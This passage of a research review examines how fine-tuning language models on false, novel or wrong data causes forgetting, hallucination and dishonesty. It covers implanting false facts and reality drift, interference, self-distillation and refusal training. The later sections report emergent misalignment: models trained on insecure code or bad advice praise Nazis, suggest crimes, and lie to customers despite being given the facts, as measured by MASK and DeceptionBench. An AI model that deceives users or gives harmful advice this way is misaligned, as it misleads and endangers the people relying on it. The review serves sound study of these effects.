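where P keeps only the part that lies along δ. The models then predicted their training documents less well. Two of the three models tested predicted ordinary text better, as they should if the trace was a bad habit. The result for the third, a small Gemma model, was unclear because its activations had changed so much that almost any replacement did some harm.

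Mixing ordinary text into the training data weakens the traces, but it also weakens the model's belief in the implanted fact. Adding only 4,000 ordinary documents to 40,000 synthetic ones weakened the traces substantially, and with 40,000 of each the guessing model did poorly. A Llama model with 1 billion weights lost its trace almost completely with the smallest amount of ordinary text, but it also believed the false claim less. In the other models, belief fell much less.

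Models trained to give risky financial advice or to express a love of cats also had these traces, while broad training on varied conversations left little or no readable trace. A trace is therefore a sign of narrow training, not specifically of training on falsehoods. A model whose traces relate to cakes does not necessarily believe anything false about other subjects.

### Telling true from false and real from invented

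The more serious worry is damage to the model's ability to tell true statements from false ones. In the LessWrong experiments, the gap between probe scores for true and false statements narrowed in both sizes of model, but for different reasons. In the 8-billion-weight models, the average score for true statements fell from 0.90 to between 0.70 and 0.83, while scores for false ones stayed near zero. In the 3-billion-weight models, scores for true statements held steady, while the average for false ones rose from 0.08 to between 0.14 and 0.18. Fitting a new probe after training did not restore the gap, so an outdated probe does not fully explain the narrowing.

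In the larger models, the loss grew with the number of training documents, from 0.10 after 40,000 to 0.15 after 60,000 and 0.21 after 80,000. The amount of training may therefore matter more than whether the documents are false, and the drop after training on mathematics problems also supports this. The experiments did not include a matched control trained on true documents, such as a copy trained on 40,000 documents of sound baking advice.

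Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, introduced a simpler test. They ask a model whether something is real or fictional, start its answer with "It is", and compare the probabilities of the two possible next words:

p = P(real) / (P(real) + P(fictional))

A model that distinguishes real things from made-up ones gives penicillin a high score and an invented drug a low one. Nutter and colleagues call the loss of this distinction "reality drift."

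Sutradhar and Roger found with this test that models trained on a single false fact are more likely to believe in invented things such as orrenite. They tested 25 copies of Qwen3-8B, each trained on 10,000 documents, and paired each of 24 invented things with a real one of the same type. The average difference between the scores for real and invented things fell by about a third, from 0.938 to 0.620. Scores for the real things rose slightly, so the whole drop came from the models believing more in the invented ones. For famous fiction such as Hogwarts, the difference fell only from 0.992 to 0.925. Standard tests of general knowledge, science and arithmetic showed no clear change, so a developer who relied on them would have missed the problem.

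Nutter and colleagues' own results raise the question of whether believing the falsehood is what does the damage. They trained Qwen3-14B on five false claims, one at a time, including that Ed Sheeran won the Olympic 100 metres in 2024. They did this in two ways. The usual way is to train the finished assistant. The alternative, which they call grafting, is to train the earlier pretrained model and then add the resulting weight changes to the assistant:

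grafted weights = assistant weights + (pretrained weights after false training − pretrained weights)

| Model | Belief in the false claims | Invented things judged real | Real minus invented | Graduate-level science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 9.8 | 5.6 | 87.3 | 62.1 |
| Usual training, complete | 92.8 | 18.5 | 67.4 | 29.7 |
| Usual training, stopped early | 84.2 | 20.5 | 60.3 | 37.0 |
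| Grafted | 81.8 | 9.1 | 80.5 | 57.9 |

The models in the last two rows believed the false claims about equally, but the grafted one kept most of its sense of reality and nearly all of its scientific ability. Much of the damage therefore seems to come from disturbing what the assistant learned late in training, as Nutter and colleagues suggest, and only a smaller part could come from believing the false claims.

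The usual training also made the model's preferences less definite. When it chose between two items, the average probability of its preferred item fell from 83 to 65 per cent, where 50 per cent would mean no preference. With grafting, it fell only to 80 per cent.

Grafting doesn't always install the belief so well. In another experiment, which used documents about an AI that cares about animal welfare, a grafted OLMo model could still tell real things from invented ones outside those documents. But it gave the invented things in the documents only a 48 per cent chance of being real, compared with 93 per cent after the usual training. It may have believed fewer other invented things partly because it had learned less. A simpler remedy is the masked tag that Slocum and colleagues put before each document. In Nutter and colleagues' tests on models trained to have hidden habits, the tag cut belief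 in unrelated invented things from 58.8 to 27.7 per cent, though the models also showed the intended habit less.

### Contradicting what a model knows

Most of these experiments can't separate the effect of contradicting old knowledge from the effect of learning anything at all. *In Praise of Stubbornness* (Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues, 2025) tries to separate them, using the older models GPT-2 and GPT-J. The researchers taught a model 2,000 facts and then 1,000 new ones that contradicted nothing. Afterwards, the smallest GPT-2 still got about 93 per cent of the first 2,000 right. When the researchers changed only neurons that earlier training had barely used, it got more than 98 per cent right.

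Then they taught the model statements that contradicted the 1,000 newer facts. After as few as 10 to 100 contradictions, its accuracy on the first 2,000 facts, which were unrelated, fell below 60 per cent. Restricting the changes to little-used neurons no longer prevented the damage, which also occurred in larger models.

In full fine-tuning, contradictions may have done more harm partly because they needed twice as many passes through the data, and more training does more damage. But they still did far more harm when Clemente and colleagues used adapters and gave both kinds of update the same amount of training, even though the models learned the contradictions less well. A better objection is that the models had learned the 2,000 facts only recently, through fine-tuning. Knowledge from thousands of pretraining documents may be harder to dislodge.

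Newer models can lose such knowledge too. In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) took four models with between 2 and 31 billion weights and replaced correct answers with false ones, such as Lyon for the capital of France. They had built a map of 432,562 facts, in which two facts are neighbours if they share a person, place or other entity. They used it to count how many answers went from right to wrong at each distance from the false one.

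In Qwen3.5-9B, false updates flipped 94 per cent of the facts directly linked to the altered ones and 75 per cent of those five links away. If the falsehoods were spreading by inference, the effect should fade faster with distance. The slow decline looks more like general disruption. Another test also points to disruption, since 100 false updates flipped 90 per cent of the model's correct answers about different entities. The scoring may exaggerate the loss, because an answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched the expected one or a known alias.

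Facts whose answers occur in many other facts were the most likely to flip. That is some comfort to anyone who wants to protect a model, because it suggests which facts to guard. Zhang and colleagues added a penalty for changing the model's answers to a small set of questions about such popular facts:

total loss = loss on the new answers + 0.1 × change in the answers to the guarded questions

This lowered the average flip rate across the five distances from 79.8 to 68.0 per cent. Guarding randomly chosen facts lowered it only to 74.7 per cent, and both rates are still very high.

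These losses are hard to reconcile with Tian and Rizoiu's result that training on false capitals hurt scores on a general exam hardly more than training on true ones. The kind of test probably explains part of the difference. A model that has partly lost a fact can still choose it over three wrong options in a multiple-choice exam, even if it would give another answer when no options are listed. The rest comes from the control. Zhang and colleagues compare each model with itself before training, so their flips include any damage that training on true answers would also have done.

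If Clemente and colleagues are right, training a model on a true statement after it has learned the false one should do the same kind of harm as training it on the false one did, because the true statement now contradicts what the model has learned. Tian and Rizoiu's corrected models fit this prediction. They gave the right capital again when asked directly, but could no longer find it in the guessing game.

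## Does learning new facts make a model hallucinate more?

Training a model on a true statement can damage what it already knows, even if the statement contradicts none of it. It may be enough that the statement is new to the model. If so, some of the errors that follow training on false statements happen because the statements are new to the model, rather than because they are false.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) by fine-tuning a model on true facts from a public database. They counted a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model knew the right one before fine-tuning.

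### Known and unknown facts

Gekhman and colleagues first tested which questions their model, Google's PaLM 2-S, could already answer. They asked each question with ten different sets of four worked examples. For each set, they recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 others sampled with some randomness, for a total of 170 answers per question. They used these answers to sort the questions into four categories.

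| Category | Most likely answer | Random draws | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Always right | Not needed | 24% |
| Maybe known | Sometimes right | Not needed | 23% |
| Weakly known | Never right | Sometimes right | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 36% |

Next they fine-tuned copies of the model on 6,142 questions with true answers, varying the share of unknown facts. The test questions were about other people, places and works, so a model could answer them only from knowledge it had before fine-tuning.

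The models learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. A model already gives a known answer a high probability, so it mainly has to learn the question format. For an unknown answer, it has to form a new association from one short question. The models did best on the test after five to ten passes through the data, when they had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones. Leaving the unknown facts out of training made almost no difference at this stage.

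The harm came later. By the fiftieth pass, the models had learned every example, and test accuracy had fallen furthest where the share of unknown facts was highest. A simple equation explained 86 per cent of the variation in accuracy:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned / all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown facts learned / all examples)

If half the examples are unknown, a model that has learned only the known half should score 36.9 + 3.65, or about 40.6 per cent. Learning the unknown half as well should lower that to 36.4 per cent. When a model was trained on such a mix, its accuracy fell by about the same amount, from a peak of 43.0 per cent to 38.8 per cent by the end of training.

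These averages understate the damage because they include many questions that the model could never answer. A model trained only on unknown facts until it had learned them got 55.8 per cent of the highly known test questions right, compared with 98.4 per cent for a model trained only on highly known facts.

All the new facts were true, so novelty alone can cause this kind of harm. Gekhman and colleagues considered using invented facts but decided against it. Training a model on a false birthplace for Barack Obama, for example, would probably replace something it knew rather than add something new.

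The harm also spread to kinds of question that never appeared in training. Learning where unfamiliar places are, for instance, could make a model worse at naming the founders of companies. Accuracy fell by up to 6 points on the new kinds of question, compared with up to 14 on the kinds in the training set. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned to give answers that its knowledge doesn't support.

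### Three explanations and a test

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan and colleagues, who include Gekhman, repeated the experiment with newer models and explained the result differently. They trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights on 8,000 highly known facts and 8,000 unknown ones, then tested it on other highly known facts. Its accuracy on these peaked at 93 per cent within the first two passes through the training data, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. When they left out the unknown facts, accuracy did not fall in this way and ended at 95.8 per cent.

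Two models with 7 and 8 billion weights followed the same pattern. Their accuracy ended at 85 to 86 per cent when training included the unknown facts and 95 to 97 per cent when it didn't. Accuracy fell more on facts that were less securely known, dropping from 64 to 43 per cent on "maybe known" facts in the small model.

Weakly known facts were an exception. Accuracy on them dropped to 4 or 5 per cent after training on highly known facts alone, but stayed near 14 per cent when the training included unknown facts. Training a model only on the facts it knows best may therefore make weakly known facts harder for it to recall.

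Kaplan and colleagues consider three explanations for the fall on well-known facts:

- **A learned habit.** Fine-tuning rewards an answer to every question, including those the model has no basis for answering, so the model learns to answer regardless of what it knows.
- **Limited capacity.** The weights can store only so much, and new facts push out old ones.
- **Interference.** Learning a new fact changes the internal representations that similar old facts depend on.

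To separate these explanations, they taught the model which countries made-up places belonged to. Some places had names recombined from real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The questions and countries were the same for both sets. If the cause were a habit of answering without knowledge, both sets should do equal harm. If it were limited capacity, the harm should depend on the number of facts, not on the names.

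Learning a million new facts lowered the model's accuracy on real places by 39 points when the facts were about places with name-like names, but by only 4 when the places had random identifiers. The model learned every new fact in both cases. Kaplan and colleagues also made intermediate names by replacing one or two pieces of a name-like word with random ones. The table shows the results for 10,000 facts of each kind, and how similar the original model's activations for these names were to its activations for real cities.

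| Kind of name | Similarity to real cities before training | Fall in accuracy on real places (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

This is strong evidence against limited capacity, since the model could store a million facts with little loss of the old ones. It is weaker evidence against a learned habit of guessing. Every random identifier begins with "Loc_", so the model could have learned to guess only when it saw that prefix. The test also used facts the model knew well, whereas a habit of guessing should matter most for questions it can't answer.

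### How writing one fact can change another

Kaplan and colleagues use an associative memory, a simple store that links subjects to answers, to explain interference. Each subject has a key, k, a list of numbers that represents it. The overlap between two keys is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers. For keys that are vectors of length 1, the overlap is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common.

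Suppose for simplicity that the answers themselves don't overlap. A training step on a new fact then changes the score of each answer j for an old subject by

Δz_j(old) = η (y_j − p_j) × (k_new · k_old)

This is the earlier formula for the effect of training on the word "Berlin", with one more factor at the end. The step size η is the same, but the probabilities p_j are now those for the new subject. Because of the last factor, an old subject receives the same push as the new one, scaled by the overlap of their keys.

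Suppose a memory holds one fact, that Milan is in Italy, and has two possible answers, Italy and Greece. For Milan, Italy scores 1 and Greece scores 0. Bergadena's key overlaps with Milan's by 0.8, so before any training, Italy scores 0.8 for Bergadena and Greece scores 0, which gives probabilities of 0.69 and 0.31.

One training step on "Bergadena is in Greece", with η = 1, moves both of Bergadena's scores by 0.69. Milan's scores move by 0.69 × 0.8, or 0.55:

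Milan, Italy: 1 − 0.55 = 0.45

Milan, Greece: 0 + 0.55 = 0.55

The memory now puts Milan in Greece, although the training never mentioned Milan. If the new place is instead Loc_fcfb46ee, which has an overlap of only 0.1 with Milan, one training step still teaches the memory that the new place is in Greece. But Milan's scores move by only about 0.05, to 0.95 for Italy and 0.05 for Greece.

When many new facts name different countries, their pushes partly cancel out. What remains behaves like a random disturbance whose typical size grows with

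η √(S / d), where S = number of new facts × average squared overlap

and d is the number of values in each key. An old fact is lost when this disturbance exceeds its lead over the next best answer. The account therefore predicts more forgetting with more facts and more overlap, and for facts with a small lead. The last prediction fits the heavier losses among "maybe known" facts.

The formula, taken literally, doesn't match the results. Using the similarities in the table as overlaps, S is roughly 1,000,000 × 0.45², or about 200,000, for a million random identifiers, and 10,000 × 0.71², or about 5,000, for 10,000 name-like places. The identifiers should have done more harm, but they caused a drop of 4 points, while the names caused a drop of 10.3. Kaplan and colleagues present the account as qualitative. Raw similarity may also be a poor measure of overlap, since even unrelated inputs can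 produce fairly similar activations in a language model.

### Learning new facts without losing old ones

If interference causes the forgetting, a developer could prevent it by limiting how far a model's answers drift during training. Kaplan and colleagues do this with self-distillation. They train the model on known facts for one pass, so that it learns the question format, and save a copy as the teacher. They then train the model, now called the student, on known and unknown facts together with a penalty for departing from the teacher:

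total loss = loss on the training answers + λ × KL(teacher ‖ student)

KL(teacher ‖ student) = Σ_j t_j ln(t_j / s_j)

Here t_j and s_j are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token j, and λ, the strength of the penalty, is 1. Dividing the underlying scores by 0.5 sharpens both sets of probabilities before the comparison.

The penalty is zero when the teacher's and student's probabilities match and rises quickly as they diverge. Suppose that, after sharpening, the teacher gives Italy a probability of 0.9 and Greece 0.1. If the student gives them 0.8 and 0.2, the penalty is about 0.04. If it gives them 0.5 each, the penalty is about 0.37.

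A developer who only wants to teach a model a task or a style can take the simpler option of training some layers and freezing the rest. A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and hold much of the model's factual knowledge. The table shows the results of each method in the model with 1.5 billion weights.

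| Method | Unknown facts learned (%) | Held-out known facts still right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.6 | 78.0 |
| Training only the feed-forward layers | 94.1 | 78.2 |
| Training only the attention layers | 1.0 | 93.1 |
| Self-distillation | 93.4 | 90.8 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on known facts only | – | 95.8 |

With self-distillation, the model learned nearly as many new facts as usual and ended only about 2 percentage points below its 93 per cent peak. Training only the attention layers protected the old facts because the model hardly learned any new ones. It still learned the task, answering 94.6 per cent of the known training questions correctly. In the larger models, training all the attention layers did cause forgetting, so Kaplan and colleagues had to restrict training to one type of weight matrix within those layers.

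Penalizing changes to the weights worked much less well than penalizing changes to the answers. Low-rank adapters also worked much less well, keeping at most 83.4 per cent of the held-out facts. The associative memory suggests that this is because a limit on the size of the weight changes treats them all alike, whereas a penalty on the answers targets the changes that make a rival answer win. In another test, the penalty on the answers worked about as well when it covered only the 76 tokens to which the teacher assigned the highest probabilities, but it had no effect with 76 tokens chosen at random.

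Kaplan and colleagues also fine-tuned the small model on 15,000 examples of ordinary instructions and answers. After ordinary fine-tuning, its accuracy on known facts was 7.4 points below the highest level seen in any run, compared with 1.7 points with self-distillation and 0.9 when only the attention layers were trained. But ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy by only 2.6 points from its starting level, or about six questions on a 229-question test, so the harm from everyday fine-tuning may be small.

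### Are the old facts gone?

A model that gives a wrong answer after fine-tuning may have lost the right one, or may still have it but fail to recall it. Two studies of made-up biographies give mixed evidence about which happens.

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a small model from scratch on biographies of invented people. As soon as the model learned facts about these people, it became confidently wrong about people it had never read about. When they fine-tuned it on new people, its knowledge of the original ones collapsed within a few hundred training steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in biographies of the original people helped the model recover this knowledge later, but did not prevent the early collapse.

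This seems to conflict with the other experiments, in which accuracy rose and then fell as the model learned the new facts. The likely reason is that those models also had to learn a question format, and the early gains from learning it could have hidden early losses. Zucchet and colleagues used the same kind of text throughout, so there were no such gains.

The model's attention patterns remained stable during the collapse, and the main effects also appeared in a tiny network with no attention. The paper concludes that the new facts corrupt the old ones in the feed-forward layers.

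In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) also found changes in attention. They trained a Qwen model on four facts about each of 2,000 invented people, such as their birth year and university. They then fine-tuned it on questions about 1,000 of these people and tested it on the other 1,000. When all the birth-year questions in the fine-tuning were instead about people absent from its earlier training, its test accuracy on birth years fell from 54.9 to 25.2 per cent. Accuracy on the other three facts fell much less.

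The same number of unknown facts did more harm when they made up all the questions of one type than when they were mixed with known facts of that type. The harm therefore depends on more than the share of unknown facts in the whole training set, which is what Gekhman and colleagues varied.

As errors increased, the model's attention shifted from the person's name to the words around it. Holding the output of the attention layers close to its original value reduced the errors on birth years and the other affected types. The two studies may be compatible, because the feed-forward layers help produce the activations that attention depends on. Changing the feed-forward layers could therefore shift the model's attention, and Kaplan and colleagues found full forgetting when they trained only those layers. But the studies also used different models and texts, and neither tested this explanation.

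Dang and colleagues then trained the model only on unknown facts for the first four fifths of the data, and on facts about people already known to it for the last fifth. Test accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts, and was much higher than when they shuffled the same examples together. It improved even on types of fact that the last fifth left out.

The people in that final portion were different from those in the test, so training on them couldn't have restored facts missing from the weights. The model must have kept many of the facts it had seemed to lose. Kaplan and colleagues also allow that some of the forgetting may be a failure of recall. A failure of recall doesn't make the wrong answers dishonest, since a model that can't retrieve the right answer may not represent its wrong one as false.

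Another result suggests that interference depends on wording as well as names. After a model was trained on one reasoning question about unknown people, its accuracy fell by 16.6 points on questions that used similar words to ask something different, but by only 6.7 points on questions that asked the same thing in different words.

### The habit of answering

Interference explains why a model gives wrong answers about things it knew, but a learned habit better explains its wrong answers to questions it could never answer. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Kang and colleagues found in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) that a model's answers to unknown questions imitate the answers it saw for unknown examples in fine-tuning. The model will make confident statements if those examples did, and it should tend to say "I don't know" if that was the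 answer they gave.

Gekhman and colleagues tried the second option by taking a training set in which half the facts were unknown to the model and replacing those answers with "I don't know". The resulting model answered 58.7 per cent of the test questions and got 61.8 per cent of those right. Of all the questions, it got about 36 per cent right and 22 per cent wrong, while the ordinary model at its best got 43 per cent right and 57 per cent wrong. Longer training didn't change its accuracy on the questions it answered. This result doesn't favour either explanation, because replacing the answers removed both the new facts and the training to guess.

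Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, offer better evidence for a habit. They split the answers in an ordinary set of assistant conversations into separate claims and tested which ones a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model could consistently recall. They made three versions of the training set, each with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals, that differed in how many of the factual claims in the answers the model knew. They then asked each trained model for biographies of 500 real people.

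| Known claims in the training answers | Biographies refused | Claims supported by Wikipedia, in the biographies given | Number of supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% | 2,679 |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% | 4,268 |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% | 3,680 |

All three models saw the same number of refusals in training, but only the one trained on known claims learned to refuse often. That model already knew the answers it was trained to give, so it could learn to refuse when it didn't know. The other two were often trained to give answers that went beyond what they knew, which taught them to answer anyway. Interference can't easily explain why those two models refused less.

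The comparison is imperfect because answers in the last version contained fewer claims than those in the first (12.6 on average, compared with 16.5), and because language models did both the sorting and the fact-checking. The caution also had drawbacks. The model trained on known claims produced the fewest correct statements, and in a related test, a model trained on similar data more often refused questions it should have answered.

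The models trained on 50 and 0 per cent known claims barely differed, whereas Gekhman and colleagues found that errors rose steadily with the number of unknown facts learned. This could be another sign that interference and learning to guess are separate effects. Interference would grow with each new fact, while a moderate number of unsupported answers might be enough to teach a model to guess.

### Does it matter whether the new facts are false?

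Gekhman and colleagues trained on true facts and Kaplan and colleagues on fictional statements about Bergadena, and both caused forgetting. Kaplan and colleagues also replaced the real countries in the answers with invented ones or with random labels. With a million places with realistic names, accuracy fell by 38 points for real countries, 38 for invented ones and 41 for random labels. What the model learned about the places made little difference, as long as their names resembled real ones.

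Other results also suggest that falsity by itself has little effect. Tian and Rizoiu found that training on false capitals lowered general exam scores barely more than training on true ones. Sun and colleagues found that priming depended on how surprising a text was.

Clemente and colleagues found that training on contradictions damaged a model's knowledge of unrelated facts far more than training on new information did. They also showed that a model processes the two differently. They recorded a pretrained GPT-2's activations as it read a statement, along with the weight changes that training on the statement would cause. A simple classifier could use these to tell with 94.7 per cent accuracy whether a statement was familiar, new or contradictory. The new statements in this test were invented, so the classifier was detecting conflict with what the model knew rather than falsehood itself.

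The associative memory gives one reason to expect extra harm from contradictions. Take Turin, another Italian city, whose key overlaps with that of the place in the training text. One training step on a statement that puts that place in Greece changes Italy's lead over Greece for Turin by

−η (1 + p_Italy − p_Greece) × overlap

where the probabilities are the model's answers for the place in the training text. If the place is new and the model spreads its guesses evenly over 100 countries, the bracket equals 1 + 0.01 − 0.01, or 1. If the text says that *Milan* is in Greece, and the model gives Italy a probability of 0.99 and Greece almost none, the bracket is about 1.99. The contradiction therefore wears down Turin's lead about twice as fast.

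This calculation doesn't depend on whether a statement is true, so correcting a false belief would do the same kind of harm. Falsehoods may do more damage than new truths mainly because they more often contradict what a model has already learned.

A decisive experiment would vary truth and contradiction separately, for example with statements like these:

| | New to the model | Contradicts what the model knows |
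|---|---|---|
| True | The real birthplace of an obscure person | A new head of government, elected after the model's training data ended |
| False | A wrong birthplace for an obscure person | A wrong birthplace for Barack Obama |

If falsity itself is harmful, the bottom row should produce more errors than the top row in both columns. If only contradiction matters, the right-hand column should produce more errors than the left, and the two rows should match.

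The four sets would need to match in other ways. Their names should overlap equally with those in the test questions, which is difficult when some people are famous and others are obscure. The wording should be the same, and the model should assign the answers about equally low probabilities before training. Researchers would also have to test what the model has already learned about each person, as Gekhman and colleagues did, because a false birthplace could contradict even a weakly learned real one.

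They should compare the models twice, once after the same amount of training and once when they have learned their new statements equally well. Otherwise, a set of statements that is harder to learn could seem more harmful only because it needed more training. The test should include questions the models could answer before training and others they couldn't, since interference and guessing affect these differently. A short final round of training on unrelated known facts, like the one Dang and colleagues used, would then show how many wrong answers were only failures of recall.

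## Does training on wrong, harmful advice make a model dishonest?

A model that has lost a fact or learned to guess can be wrong without being dishonest. The idea that training on a narrow task might make a model dishonest on unrelated subjects comes from an experiment with computer code.

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with code that contained undisclosed security holes. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the model then praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied in answer to factual questions. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. Training on secure code for the same requests did not cause it. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions, the misaligned models chose the right answer only 47.4 per cent of the time, less often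 than the original model. But Ren and colleagues point out that tests like TruthfulQA mostly measure accuracy rather than honesty.

### Bad advice in nine subjects

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) extended the experiment to cover code and eight other subjects: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions for each of the eight, with a correct, a subtly wrong and an obviously wrong answer to every question. The obviously wrong answers were often absurd, such as telling someone never to see a doctor. The subtly wrong ones included more technical detail.

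The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set, then gave it 44 unrelated prompts. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers both caused broad misalignment in every subject, while correct answers did not. The subtly wrong answers caused slightly more, but this may be due to the scoring. Models trained on obviously wrong answers gave joke replies more often, and the grader counted these as incoherent instead of malicious.

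The main score counted only malicious intent and the promotion of illegal or unethical acts, so it shows that training on bad advice can make a model harmful but gives little evidence about whether the model believes what it says.

### A character behind the answers

To find out what had changed inside the model, the OpenAI researchers used a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that breaks an activation h down into a few features chosen from a very large set, in this case 2.1 million:

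h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Each d is the fixed direction of a feature, and each a is that feature's current strength. The researchers picked the 1,000 features that had grown most after training on wrong answers. They added each one to the original model's activations as it answered, to see which caused bad behaviour.

In ordinary text, the feature with the strongest effect was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced replies in the style of a comic villain, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. The change in this feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others tested.

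The proposed explanation is that a model learns many characters from its original training text, some of whom give bad advice. Making such a character more active is an easy way to lower the loss on wrong answers, but it also brings out the character's other habits. A toy calculation shows why this could happen quickly. If a model were weighing up whether a bad or a good character wrote the answers, each answer would change the odds:

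new odds = old odds × P(answer | bad character) / P(answer | good character)

Suppose the odds of a bad character against a good one start at one in a million, and the bad character gives a wrong answer half the time while the good one does 1 per cent of the time. Each wrong answer multiplies the odds by 50, so four make the bad character about six times as likely as the good one. A correct answer roughly halves the odds. Real training adjusts weights gradually and doesn't follow this rule, but correct answers did counteract wrong ones. In the mixtures tested, GPT-4o became mildly misaligned when 25 per cent of the health answers were wrong, or when 75 per cent of the code was insecure. The toxic persona feature was already more active at 5 per cent.

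Adding this feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not make its factual answers less accurate, so the feature doesn't simply control dishonesty. Adding a different feature, linked to sarcasm and satire, did make the factual answers less accurate. Some of the false answers may therefore come from the model taking on a joking character. The experiment didn't measure whether the model represented those answers as false.

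Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, looked for specific traits. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes how they prompted a model to show a trait, then to suppress it, and compared the activations:

v = average activation when showing the trait − average activation when suppressing it

They did this for evil, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and hallucination. The effect of fine-tuning on a trait is then the distance the model has moved along v:

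shift = (average h_trained − average h_original) · v / |v|

Models with a larger shift expressed the trait more strongly. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues report that Chen and colleagues also found that training on flawed solutions to mathematics problems made a model more evil by this measure, which is surprising because mathematical errors seem harmless. However, dishonesty is not one of the three traits.

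### Measuring lies separately from mistakes

The MASK benchmark, which counts a lie when a statement made under pressure contradicts the model's neutral answer, comes closer to measuring dishonesty. Ren and colleagues wrote 1,500 situations for it, such as drafting a press release for a company with something to hide. They ask the neutral question three times, and for yes-or-no facts they add two related questions. If the neutral answers are inconsistent, they record that the model has no belief. The score is the share of situations without a lie:

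honesty score = 1 − (lies / all situations)

To check this method, the researchers asked GPT-4o, outside the situation, whether its earlier statement had been true. Its answers matched the benchmark's result in 83.6 per cent of cases.

A model can score high on honesty without telling the truth, because evasive replies and cases where it has no settled belief don't count as lies. It can therefore raise its score by dodging questions or by becoming less sure of what it knows.

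Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, used MASK to test three models after training on data from Chen and colleagues. The data came in sound, subtly wrong and severely wrong versions. The results are clearest for advice on finance and law. The table gives honesty scores for situations in which MASK supplies the relevant fact.

| Model and training subject | Sound advice | Subtly wrong | Severely wrong |
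|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, finance | 49.3 | 21.2 | 15.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, law | 52.6 | 20.1 | 11.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, finance | 64.2 | 24.1 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, law | 65.7 | 26.6 | 16.8 |
| Qwen3 32B, finance | 39.1 | 20.8 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3 32B, law | 39.1 | 8.4 | 9.5 |

Every model trained on wrong advice scored at least 18 points below the copy trained on sound advice. Forgetting can't easily explain this gap, because the models were given the relevant facts. In one situation, a model was given the information that a product was under investigation for harmful substances, and it told a customer that the product was healthy.

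Other results from the same study are much less consistent. After training on severely wrong medical answers, Qwen2.5 scored 32.5 on facts supplied in the prompt, compared with 74.5 after training on sound ones. But its score rose from 85.6 to 98.4 when it was asked to write disinformation, and training on insecure code raised its score on supplied facts from 43.1 to 53.3. In situations about statistics, sound training accounted for most of the drop, since secure code alone lowered the score from 50.0 to 12.5. Hu and colleagues also compared statements with the model's neutral answer "or the ground truth", so some of the statements they counted as lies could be errors, though this matters less when the prompt supplies the fact.

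They also used DeceptionBench, a set of 180 questions that tests whether a model's final answer contradicts the conclusion of its written reasoning. Llama's deception rate was 34.5 per cent after training on severely wrong medical answers and 22.2 per cent after training on sound ones. For Qwen2.5, the rates were 22.8 and 17.8 per cent, and training on wrong mathematics slightly lowered its rate. A later report from the same laboratory, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), repeated the experiment on four models and found more dishonesty and deception in all of them.

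### How much bad advice does it take?

A developer is more likely to accidentally train on a few bad examples than on thousands. Hu and colleagues therefore mixed wrong medical answers into 10,000 ordinary instructions and answers. The table shows the honesty scores for Llama 3.1 8B in three kinds of situation.

| Wrong answers added | Supplied facts | Disinformation | Statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
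| Original model, no new training | 47.8 | 48.0 | 70.8 |
| None, ordinary data only | 62.8 | 42.4 | 29.2 |
| 1% | 50.4 | 28.8 | 29.2 |
| 2% | 43.1 | 28.0 | 18.8 |
| 5% | 44.2 | 28.0 | 24.0 |
| 10% | 39.4 | 39.2 | 17.7 |
| 20% | 33.9 | 27.2 | 15.6 |
| 30% | 35.8 | 28.8 | 21.9 |

The effect of the wrong answers should be measured against the model trained on ordinary data only. Compared with that model, about 100 wrong answers lowered Llama's honesty by 12 points on supplied facts and 14 points on disinformation, and left it unchanged on statistics. Compared with the original model, Llama appears slightly more honest on supplied facts after training on the wrong answers, because the ordinary data had raised that score by 15 points. The ordinary data also caused most of the fall on statistics from the original model's score.

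Llama became less honest without a general decline in ability. After training on data with 5 per cent wrong answers, it scored 70.2 on a general exam, compared with 69.8 after training on ordinary data alone, and its mathematics score was the same.

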